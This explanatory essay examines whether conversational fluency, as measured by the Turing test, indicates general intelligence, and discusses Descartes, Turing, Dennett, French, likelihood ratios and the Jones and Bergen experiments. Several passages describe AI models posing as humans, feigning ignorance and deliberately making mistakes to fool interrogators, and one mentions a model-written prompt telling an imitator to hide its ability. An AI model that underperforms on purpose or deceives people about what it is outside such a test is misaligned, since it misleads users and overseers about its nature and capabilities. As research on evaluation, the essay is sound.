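# Conversational fluency as a test of general intelligence, and unfamiliar word problems and new games as alternatives

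## What is the argument against judging intelligence by conversation?

Conversational fluency is the ability to produce apt, humanlike replies in open conversation. Since 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, many people have treated it as the leading sign that a machine is intelligent. Critics object that a machine can learn to converse fluently by imitating what people have already written. They prefer to test it on tasks with no recorded answer, such as a new word problem or a game whose rules the tester has just invented.

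The objection to judging intelligence by conversation is older than today's chatbots. In January 2015 some 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, to discuss updating the Turing test, according to one of the organisers, writing in Scientific American. One event they considered was based on ambiguous pronouns. For example, if a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was Styrofoam, a reader needs to know a little about Styrofoam, as well as grammar, to tell whether "it" means the ball or the table. The objection has become more pressing since 2023 because language models have done well on several Turing-style tests, as *Who are you?* (2026) notes.

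### Language models, the Turing test and validity

A large language model (or language model) is an AI system that developers first train to predict text. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The training program takes a stretch of text from the web and has the model predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. The program then compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model can write whole passages, one token at a time. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, often by rewarding good answers, so "it imitates text" describes only the first stage of training.

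In the Turing test, an interrogator chats by text with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, adapted it from a parlour game with a man and a woman by putting a machine in the man's place. Researchers today mostly use a simpler version in which both hidden players try to seem human, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with five-minute conversations. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang.

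Whether such a result is evidence of intelligence is a question of validity. A test is valid if it measures what people say it measures. This is obvious for a ruler, but intelligence has no agreed scale, a contrast that *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws for AI tests in general. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the thing of interest. They break a test into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. For the Turing test, the phenomenon (on the usual reading) is intelligence, the task is a chat, and the metric is how often interrogators choose wrongly. Critics object to inferring intelligence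 from the chat. Weak inferences of this sort are common. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

General intelligence means competence across many kinds of task, including kinds for which nobody prepared the system. That last condition matters because, as *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out, a large collection of narrow skills can come close to satisfying a definition that only counts tasks, yet lack the ability the definition was meant to capture. The AI researcher François Chollet tried to close that gap in 2019 by defining intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", roughly how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) compares this with several rival definitions and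 finds fault with all of them.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use a looser standard in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. They look for breadth across domains and depth within them and, as Johnson reports for the University of California, conclude that current language models already qualify. How much novelty matters depends partly on the definition of intelligence. Under this looser standard, a good exam result can be accepted more or less as it stands, but someone who follows Chollet will first want to know whether the candidate had practised on the same questions.

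### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the case against conversation runs as follows.

1. People have written down an enormous amount of conversation, and developers train language models on much of it.
2. A good enough imitator of that text will converse well, whether or not it is generally competent.
3. So fluent conversation is to be expected from a generally competent system and from a mere imitator alike.
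4. A task that is really new has no recorded answer to imitate.
5. A mere imitator should therefore usually fail it, while a generally competent system should often succeed.
6. So new tasks separate the two kinds of system, and conversation does not.

Hardly anyone disputes that the training text is full of conversation. The claim that imitation is enough to hold a conversation is less certain, especially when the conversation ranges widely, because an interrogator can introduce a new task by typing out a new puzzle. Few interrogators do this (Jones and Bergen found questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games), so the argument applies best to conversation as people ordinarily conduct it, and less well to the full range of what an interrogator could type.

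The claim that new problems will stump an imitator depends on what counts as imitation. A program that only replayed stored sentences would fail immediately, but one that had learned how proofs or turn-taking games tend to work might make some progress on a problem it had never seen. If it made enough progress, it would be hard to say why that isn't competence. The strongest version of the claim is testable. It holds that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and so, in Johnson's summary, "must fail on truly new problems". Chen and colleagues reject this version.

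Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, presented an early version of the argument as a story. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands message each other through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics but doesn't know what any of the words refer to taps the cable and learns how one of them tends to reply. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send back a stock compliment. When the islander is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

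They were writing about meaning rather than intelligence, and they concluded that training on the form of language alone cannot, even in principle, teach what it means. The six steps don't need a conclusion that strong. The story also shows that whether a problem is new depends on what the solver has already seen. A bear attack is new to the octopus, which had overheard two people chatting, but not to a model trained on the web, whose training data includes many survival guides. Sensible advice about bears from a current chatbot would therefore show very little about how it handles new problems.

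This explains the interest in new-task probes, which are tasks invented for a test so that the system cannot have seen them, or close copies of them, before. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a "Gardner test", named after the puzzle writer Martin Gardner, in which an AI is "surprised with the rules of a game" and has to play by them without human help. The simplest way to do this is to reveal the rules only when play begins. Newly invented puzzles or mathematical operations would also work. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the process by having a language model describe new games and write their code, then training other programs to play them by self-play.

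### How far a pass should move an observer

The argument is really about evidence, and a standard piece of probability makes it exact. The evidential strength of passing a test is the likelihood ratio

P(pass | general) / P(pass | imitator)

that is, the probability that a generally competent system passes, divided by the probability that a mere imitator passes. An observer multiplies the odds held before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the observer exactly where they started, however impressive the performance.

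Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be generally competent or an imitator. The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. If a generally competent system passes a conversation test with probability 0.95 and an imitator passes with probability 0.90, the ratio is about 1.06, and a pass raises the observer's probability that the system is generally competent from 50% to about 51%. If the probabilities on a new task are 0.90 and 0.10, the ratio is 9, and a pass raises it from 50% to 90%. The table adds two more invented cases and shows how a failure would change the observer's estimate.

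| Test (all figures invented) | General system passes | Imitator passes | Ratio for a pass | Probability of "general" after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| New task | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| "New" task with close copies in the training data | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Long interrogation by experts | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 78% | 12% |

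The chance that a general system passes is nearly the same in every row, so the strength of a pass as evidence depends almost entirely on the chance that an imitator passes. If that chance rises because the supposedly new task resembles something in the training data, the new task becomes weaker evidence than a tough conversation. The last column shows that, on these figures, failing an ordinary chat is much stronger evidence against general intelligence than passing one is for it.

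Repeating the conversation test makes a lucky pass less likely, but the test's critics are worried about skill at imitation. If the runs were independent, 41 passes in a row at a ratio of 1.06 would provide slightly more evidence than one pass on the new task. But an imitator good enough to fool one interrogator will probably fool the next one by the same means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* correctly says that enough long runs with expert interrogators can make a lucky pass as unlikely as one wishes. The longer sessions and the expertise, rather than the repetition, would lower a skilled imitator's chance of passing.

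Nobody knows how likely the best possible imitator would be to pass, because nobody has one to test. A crude imitator has been tested. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that no one regards as intelligent, and interrogators took it for the human in 23% of games. For language models, the likelihood is disputed. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which these models generate text explains their behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that they understand or are intelligent. On that view, an imitator would very probably pass almost any test of behaviour, including new tasks. But the mechanism, described that generally, is as consistent with wrong answers as with right ones. No result can count for or against the view unless the sceptic names in advance something an imitator could not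 do.

### Three claims in one

Critics of conversation tests often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that fluency is not sufficient for general intelligence, that it is not necessary, and that unfamiliar tasks are a better test.

Mahowald and colleagues argue that fluency is not sufficient for intelligence, and they call the opposite assumption, "good at language -> good at thought", a fallacy. They find the mistake understandable, because until recently every fluent sentence people met came from someone who could also think. If the claim means only that fluency does not guarantee intelligence, most people will accept it, but it does little harm to the Turing test, because hardly any test guarantees anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Turing as claiming only that passing the test makes intelligence more probable. To damage that position, a critic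 has to show that the likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning that unintelligent imitators pass almost as often as intelligent speakers do.

The evidence that intelligence does not require fluent language comes mostly from neurology. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many cases of people with severe language impairments who can still do mathematics, follow non-verbal instructions and reason about causes. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost all but a handful of words, can play chess. Language and reasoning may not be entirely separate, however. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports poorer reasoning in people with aphasia or delayed language, but an injury that harms language can easily harm something else as well, so the link need not mean that reasoning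 depends on language.

This second claim does not contradict Turing's proposal, because he offered conversation as good evidence of intelligence and never said that intelligence required it. The claim does matter for interpreting failures. A machine that refused to lie would fail if asked whether it was a machine, however intelligent it was. GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games without instructions to adopt a persona and about twice that share with them, but a few lines about slang and shyness are unlikely to have doubled its intelligence.

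The third claim, that new tasks are a better test, could be true even if new tasks were not a very good test. It could also be false while the other two were true, if testers kept setting "new" tasks that were not new. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1, a deliberately simple test of problem-solving in unfamiliar situations, shows something beyond "pure memorized skill" but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is". The calculation that took the observer to 90% considered only a generally competent system and a mere imitator. A third possibility is a system that adapts a little but not widely. If it has an invented 0.60 chance of passing the new task, and the observer starts with all three equally likely, a pass leaves the imitator at about 6% but raises general competence only to 56%, with most of the rest going to the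 system that adapts a little.

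## Did Turing propose a test of conversation or of problem solving?

Some three centuries before Turing, René Descartes treated conversation and competent action as two separate tests. In Part V of his *Discourse on Method* (1637), he asked how anyone could tell a machine built to look human from a real person. One test was whether it could talk. Descartes could conceive of a machine that produced words when touched, and even one that cried out in pain if touched in a certain spot, but not one that arranged its words to fit the meaning of everything people said in front of it, as "even the most stupid human beings can do". The other test was whether it could act competently in every situation. A machine might do some things as well as a person or better, but Descartes expected it to fail at others, and so to reveal that it was not acting from understanding. *Descartes's two tests for mind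 (and especially for animal mind)*, which quotes both passages in Massey's translation, calls the tests the Language Test and the Action Test.

Descartes thought that any machine would fail both tests, so he had no reason to discuss what passing only one would mean. But the action test is clearly about generality. He noted that a clock measures time more exactly than people can, and that many animals are better than people at particular things. He didn't credit those animals with understanding, because they did so badly at many other things. The language test also requires breadth, since the machine has to reply to anything anyone might say, but it only requires the machine to talk.

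Descartes was pessimistic because he thought no machine could have enough capacity. He wrote that reason is a "universal instrument", whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action, and no machine could have enough arrangements for every occasion in life. Turing had an answer by 1950. A digital computer with enough storage can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states, so an engineer can give it a new ability by writing a new program instead of building new parts. He therefore dismissed the complaint that machines lack variety as a complaint that they lack storage. He may well have known he was answering Descartes, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites archival evidence that he was aware of Descartes's language test when he wrote his paper.

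### What Turing's interrogator asks

Turing's sample questions include very little small talk. The interrogator first asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, claiming no talent for poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness answers 105621 after about 30 seconds. Finally, the interrogator sets a chess problem with a lone king against a king and rook, and after 15 seconds the witness gives the rook move that mates.

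The chess answer is right, but the sum is wrong. The correct total is 105721, and the witness seems to have forgotten to carry a 1 into the hundreds column. Turing doesn't comment on the error where it appears, so it could be his own slip or the printer's. But it fits his reply, fourteen pages later, to the objection that a machine's "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic would expose it. He said that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose to confuse the interrogator. A mathematics examiner would mark 105621 wrong, but in the imitation game it may well be a better answer than 105721, especially after a humanlike pause.

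Turing proposed a test conducted through conversation. The interrogator can pose problems but has to judge which witness is human, so solving a problem helps the machine only when failing to solve it would look inhuman.

Turing chose questions and answers because they could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". He left out physical performance because he saw no point in penalising a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, and he did not let the interrogator demand practical demonstrations. An interrogator can ask how to get a sofa round a tight corner but cannot ask the witness to move one. This preserves much of Descartes's action test, but only the part that can be done through typed answers.

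He also described a version with a single witness, which he compared to an oral examination. It tests whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's comparison to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness says that nobody wants that comparison. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's jolly Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

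Each of these questions depends on the previous answer, so a memorised commentary on the poem would soon run out. This part of the paper comes closest to a test with unfamiliar tasks. It also shows that Turing had considered the worry about imitation and thought persistent questioning could address it.

Turing's forecast was much less demanding. He predicted that in about fifty years computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. People have since treated this as a pass mark. When a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of judges at a competition in 2014, some claimed that it had passed the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the five minutes and the 70% belong to the prediction, and that a tester can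 change both and still be using Turing's test. The test could therefore be good even if the forecast had been badly wrong. Meeting the forecast might not settle much either. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona were right in only 27% of games, far below Turing's 70%, but most of them never set it a problem like the ones in his paper.

### Can a few questions reveal wide competence?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of the test as Turing described it. In *Can Machines Think?* (first published in 1985), Dennett (2004) argued that people greatly underestimate how much the test demands. In the unrestricted version, the judge may ask anything one could ask a person. Dennett inferred that no machine could win without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things, so a short test is enough. He called this the quick-probe assumption.

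Sampling explains why this is plausible. Suppose a machine can give a satisfactory answer to a fraction *q* of the questions that a judge might ask, and the judge picks *k* of them independently and at random. The probability that it answers all of them satisfactorily is

P(no bad answer) = q^k

A judge can find gaps in a machine's abilities by asking a sample of questions, without covering every subject. A machine that can answer half the questions has about one chance in a thousand of answering all ten in a sample of ten. One that can answer 90% has a 35% chance of answering all ten, but only about a 0.5% chance of answering all fifty in a sample of fifty.

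As with a poll, though, the result depends on how the sample is drawn. The fraction *q* refers only to the questions this judge might ask, which may be a small and predictable part of all possible questions. If nine in ten of a judge's questions are chat about hobbies and the weekend, a machine that can only chat has *q* = 0.9, and its results look the same to the judge as those of a machine that can handle nine-tenths of all possible questions.

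A good judge must therefore be willing to ask unusual questions and able to recognise a bad answer. A judge who didn't check the wrong sum would learn nothing from it. The judge also has to decide how to treat refusals. Turing's witness avoids writing a sonnet by claiming to be no good at poetry, as a person might, and a machine can do the same whenever a question seems likely to expose it. Each refusal the judge accepts reduces the number of questions that count. GPT-4.5's shy persona probably made short or evasive answers easier to accept.

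Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows Dennett's labels for two ways of judging, "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". Rapaport's friendly judge is an ordinary person who cannot tell the machine from a human or isn't trying to. The aggressive judge is an AI expert who runs a sophisticated experiment and finds a difference. The distinction is useful, but each judge is partly defined by the result, so it doesn't help predict how a strong machine would fare against a hostile expert. Rapaport is surely right that there is no single Turing test, but a family of tests with different rules. The first public trial, in Boston, was restricted. According to the website Gigamonkeys, the organisers restricted it because no program of the day had a chance of succeeding in an open-ended conversation.

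Even an excellent judge can go wrong if the machine's builders prepared for the questions, and the more people care about passing, the more they will build for the test. Dennett illustrated the quick probe with a test for great cities: on a randomly chosen day, a visitor should be able to hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city with all of these almost certainly has much more to offer. But a small town preparing for the test could hire an orchestra and a chef, borrow a painting, and pass without becoming a great city. *The Flawed Turing Test* makes much the same point with a school inspector assessing pupils' all-round education, and its author would bet that the first machine to pass will not be intelligent.

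The assumption also depends on the machine's abilities going together roughly as they do in people. Someone who can discuss scansion, find a mate with a rook and add five-digit numbers can usually also plan a journey or learn a card game. People can infer this from ample experience of one another, but they have much less experience of machines. Descartes's clock, for example, is very precise at one task and has no ability at any other. Philosophers have also imagined a machine that looks up every reply in an astronomically large table, and for that machine the assumption would fail completely.

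Dennett's claim is therefore much stronger for an unpredictable judge and a machine that nobody has trained for the test than for a five-minute chat with a model trained on a large part of the web. In *Turing’s Brainchild*, he later compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop because it turns delicate judgements into indisputable results. The test does give a definite verdict on whom the judge took for the human, but deciding what that verdict implies about intelligence still requires delicate judgement.

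A judge can be less predictable by setting a puzzle. In a recent forum discussion, a contributor argued that Turing's chess problem is a precedent for including other games and puzzles, and gave ARC-AGI-2 as an example. Its tasks ask the solver to work out how one pattern of coloured squares turns into another. A judge could laboriously describe a grid of up to 30 by 30 squares in text and ask the witness to recreate the answer in a drawing program. The contributor's argument about the rules is sound, since nothing in Turing's paper forbids this. The contributor also assumed that a language model would fail, but that assumption is now dated, because models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen sharply since its release in 2025.

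### French's seagulls

If a judge can ask anything, some questions will have little to do with intelligence. The psychologist Robert French based an objection on this in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He accepted that a machine able to pass would be intelligent, but argued that no machine could pass without having experienced the world as people do. He concluded that the test detects human intelligence rather than intelligence in general.

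French made the point with a parable. On a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls, two philosophers give up trying to define flight and invent a Seagull Test. They watch a real seagull and a candidate flying machine on separate radar screens, and certify the machine only if they can never tell which is which. The test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also wrongly excludes helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, because it tests for what French calls "flight as practiced by a Nordic seagull".

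A person's equivalent of the seagull's characteristic dip is a web of unconscious associations. People recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". An interrogator could measure such timings in a group of volunteers the day before the test, then see which witness's timings matched theirs better. If that seems unfair, the interrogator could ask both witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear and then for a glamorous film star. "Flugly" sounds rather sweet for a bear, probably because it recalls "snugly" and "cuddly", though it is in no dictionary. The interrogator could also ask about ordinary things, such as dry leaves as hiding places. French would give them perhaps 4 out of 10, a rating that draws on childhood experience of autumn.

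French thought that no rule could exclude such questions, because the same associations affect answers to ordinary questions about poetry, jokes or analogies. A being just like a person except for having eyes on its knees would experience crawling, bicycles and long trousers differently, and enough questions would reveal the difference, but nobody would call it less intelligent for that. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), French repeated his conclusion that even Turing's original version was "already too hard and too anthropocentric" to be a reasonable test of general machine intelligence.

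The objection combines a prediction with a complaint about what the test measures, and the prediction has held up badly. Turney (2002), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body can answer French's questions by using statistics from a very large collection of text. This can work because people write about experiences such as hiding in leaves. Language models learn from vastly more text, and it would be surprising if they couldn't rate "Flugly" sensibly. The complaint still stands and is, if anything, more serious now. French feared that intelligent machines would fail his questions because they weren't human. Turney's result suggests that unintelligent machines might also pass, since the questions test associations between words, which an imitator of text should be good at.

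Turing never made conversation a requirement for intelligence, so French's example of helicopters, which fly but fail a test for flight, doesn't refute Turing's proposal. Turing called the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person "a very strong one", but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. His reply keeps the test logically sound, but the test still doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a machine that fails it is intelligent. French also noted that the test doesn't measure degrees of intelligence, although spiders, dogs, eight-year-olds and adults clearly differ in it. He suggested looking instead at abilities such as learning new concepts and adapting old ones to new surroundings, which are close to what new-task probes are meant to measure.

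### New tasks within Turing's rules

An interrogator can give the witnesses a new task without breaking any of Turing's rules, for example by inventing a board game that morning, typing out its rules and asking both witnesses to play. If the person picks up the game and the machine keeps making illegal moves, the interrogator can identify the machine and has evidence that it adapts poorly. Setting new tasks is therefore one way to run Turing's test well. They provide the unpredictable questions that Dennett's argument depends on, and they rely less than French's rating games on the experience of a human childhood.

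This arrangement fails when the machine is better at the new task than the person. A witness who returned a flawless 900-square grid within seconds would look more like a machine than one who gave up in annoyance. To win, a capable machine would have to hide its ability, as Turing's witness may have done with the sum. A score based on resemblance to a person then doesn't show how capable the machine is, which is what a tester of general intelligence most wants to know.

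The remedy is to score the answers instead of asking who is human, and to compare the scores with a human baseline, meaning the scores of people who meet the same task for the first time under the same conditions. This gives up the imitation game but keeps Turing's idea that an examiner can learn what a machine can do by asking it well-chosen questions. The machine also no longer has to chat, so a tester can give it the board directly and let it move the pieces. This restores some of the action that Descartes asked for, which Turing's teleprinter excluded.

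## What do people judge when they judge a conversation?

Simple programs sometimes passed for people long before language models existed. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published the best known of them, ELIZA, in 1966. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords and used templates to rearrange the sentence into a reply. If a user typed that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase. In its most famous script, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, who can answer almost any remark with another question without seeming odd. Some users thought the program understood them, and researchers now call the tendency to see humanlike qualities in simple programs the ELIZA effect.

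Eugene Goostman, the program that convinced 33% of judges in 2014 that it was human, had a different excuse for its mistakes. It played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, so judges could blame gaps in his knowledge on his age and odd sentences on his English. Neither program could do much, but each played a role that gave people a reason to forgive poor answers.

### The Jones and Bergen experiments

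Language models can do far more than either program, but their results also depend heavily on the role they play. The best evidence is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of the experiment in which interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. It adds a longer replication to the March 2025 preprint.

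The two researchers recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as an interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw the two chats side by side and had up to five minutes. The software delayed the AI's messages according to their length, so that its reply speed wouldn't give it away. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation had eight messages, which left an interrogator about four to test each witness.

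Two of the systems, GPT-4.5 and Meta's large model LLaMa-3.1-405B, each played under two sets of instructions, or prompts. The short prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it the rules, a description of the screen and some recent news. The persona prompt added the character of the introverted young person who uses slang and is familiar with internet culture. Jones and Bergen had chosen this character after trying five prompts on seven models, so the results with it show what a fairly well-prepared model can do, rather than how models behave by default.

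The experiment included ELIZA as a check on the interrogators. Interrogators who weren't paying attention would do no better than chance, and any machine would then pass. If interrogators could reliably tell the person from ELIZA, they were at least trying, and the format let them succeed. The table shows each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human.

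| AI witness | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Both groups | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

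ELIZA did much worse than chance in both groups, so the check worked, but it doesn't protect against small samples. GPT-4.5 with the short prompt won 32 of its 76 games against online participants. That is not significantly below half, so by the usual criterion it passed with them, though it clearly failed with the students. With so few games, a system that people can identify somewhat more often than not may well pass. GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't have this problem, because its win rate was significantly above half in both groups.

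Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 15-minute games. It had 205 online participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, only marginally better than chance, and LLaMa won 56%, so 15 minutes was clearly not enough to expose either model. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games against online participants, so the extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, but a nine-point difference between samples of this size could easily be luck.

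### What interrogators ask

The interrogators mostly asked the kinds of questions people ask a stranger. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. A game could fall into several categories. They asked whether the witness was human in 19% of games and checked whether it knew about things like the weather or the game's screen in 13%. They asked questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing used in his own example, in 12%.

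Some of the popular questions were among the least useful. Interrogators did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the training data contain so much writing about things like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators perhaps chose these subjects because they feel the most human, but if Jones and Bergen are right, they are also the subjects on which a model has the most text to imitate.

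Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. Critics of conversation tests would expect this, since there are few recorded replies to a burst of random letters. But both strategies were rare, and the people who tried them may have been better interrogators. Randomly assigning some interrogators to say strange things would separate the two explanations.

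The students were harder to fool than the online participants, and it is difficult to tell how much of this was due to their questions. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, but they were also more accurate with all but one of the strategies, so their questions can't be the whole explanation. Having more in common with the human witnesses may have helped, since a fellow student knows the current slang and where people eat lunch on campus. Even so, most of the students picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student.

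### Why ignorance looks human

When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing (27%) or the way the conversation flowed (23%). Many cited only a gut feeling. Verdicts were most accurate when interrogators cited how a witness handled questions or what the witness didn't know. One interrogator judged a witness to be human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

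An interrogator who wants to find the person has good reason to count a right answer to an obscure history question against the witness. Suppose that the question would stump 70% of people but only 1% of language models answering as well as they can (the figures are invented). A wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the witness is human by 0.70/0.01, or 70, while a right answer multiplies them by 0.30/0.99, or about 0.3.

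The calculation assumes that the model is trying to answer correctly. If the model pretends not to know things, for example by playing an ordinary young person, good reasoning can lead the interrogator to the wrong conclusion. Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist and co-author, gave a similar explanation for the wins in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models won by making mistakes as a human would rather than by showing off knowledge.

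OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have worked out without help what makes an imitator seem human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, used it in a three-party test in Finnish. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. In the resulting prompt, the aim is "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to seem like a believable ordinary person. The imitator may forget details, dodge questions and change its mind slightly, and should avoid "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly". Bergen had said that models could appear humanlike but were less able to work out what that would take, which was a fair reading of GPT-4.5's results with the short prompt but now looks dated.

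Using this prompt, GPT-5.2 passed. Each of 36 judges sent written questions to a person and to the model, in games lasting from 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted the opposite, partly because models see much less Finnish than English in training. They scored the judges with an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

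The 36 judges scored 0.03, on a scale where 1 means every judge was right and 0 means they did no better than chance. With so few judges, the margin of error is about a third of a point either way, so the result doesn't rule out judges who are right about twice as often as they are wrong. The software also helped the model by telling it to match the length of the human's answer.

### A test of humanlikeness

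Jones and Bergen conclude that their experiment is better understood as a test of humanlikeness than as a direct test of intelligence. In 1950, people may have expected to identify a machine mainly by its lack of intelligence. Computers have since become so good at arithmetic and chess that these abilities no longer suggest a human, and interrogators look for a personality instead.

Jones and Bergen explain that when interrogators judge "humanlikeness", they compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI behave. A machine can fit their idea of a person better than a particular human does, or differ more from their idea of AI. This is how GPT-4.5 could beat an actual person in almost three out of four games, which would be impossible if the test measured how closely a witness resembled a person. ELIZA seems to have benefited from differing from interrogators' idea of AI in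 some of the games it won. One interrogator thought it was human because "they were sarcastic", and another doubted that an AI would be so rude.

The results for ELIZA and GPT-4o show that a verdict can reveal little about ability. GPT-4o can write working programs and explain a legal clause, and ELIZA can do neither, but interrogators chose GPT-4o as the human in 21% of its games and ELIZA in 23%. The likelihood ratio for GPT-4o over ELIZA is therefore 0.21/0.23, or about 0.9, so an observer who heard that an interrogator had taken one of them for the human would learn almost nothing about which it was. For GPT-4.5 with its persona, the ratio over ELIZA is 0.73/0.23, or about 3.2, so the test can distinguish a capable model from a crude imitator if someone has told the model how to behave. This doesn't resolve the critics' concern, because no one doubted that ELIZA lacked ability, and they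 are worried about an imitator as fluent as GPT-4.5.

If verdicts depend on what interrogators expect, they can also change while the machines stay the same. People who get used to chatbots that use slang may stop treating slang as a sign of a human, and the same model with the same prompt would then win less often. Anyone comparing win rates across years would have to work out how much of any change came from the machines and how much from the judges.

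Whether a system passes also depends on the medium. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a Turing test for systems that talk aloud, with 2,968 human judgements of conversations involving nine systems and 28 people. None of the systems passed, and the human judges were right 73% of the time. So language models have so far succeeded only in typed conversation, where judges can't use a voice as a clue.

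### Can cheap tricks explain the wins?

Jones and Bergen argue that a model can't pass their version of the test by superficial tricks alone, even though a few lines about slang can take it from failing to passing. They accept that interrogators' interest in style gives some support for suspecting a trick, and they think a model might fail for superficial reasons. But the machine competes directly with a real person each time, so it has to do more than seem plausibly human. To pass, it must appear more human than half of the people it meets.

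Comparing two witnesses directly is a real improvement over judging one alone. An interrogator with a single witness has only an imagined person for comparison, and can be too suspicious of everyone or too trusting. With two witnesses, the interrogator knows that exactly one is human and can compare their answers. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) used one witness at a time, and interrogators accepted real people as human in only 66% of games and the best GPT-4 prompt in 49.7%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported similar figures of 67% for people and 54% for GPT-4.

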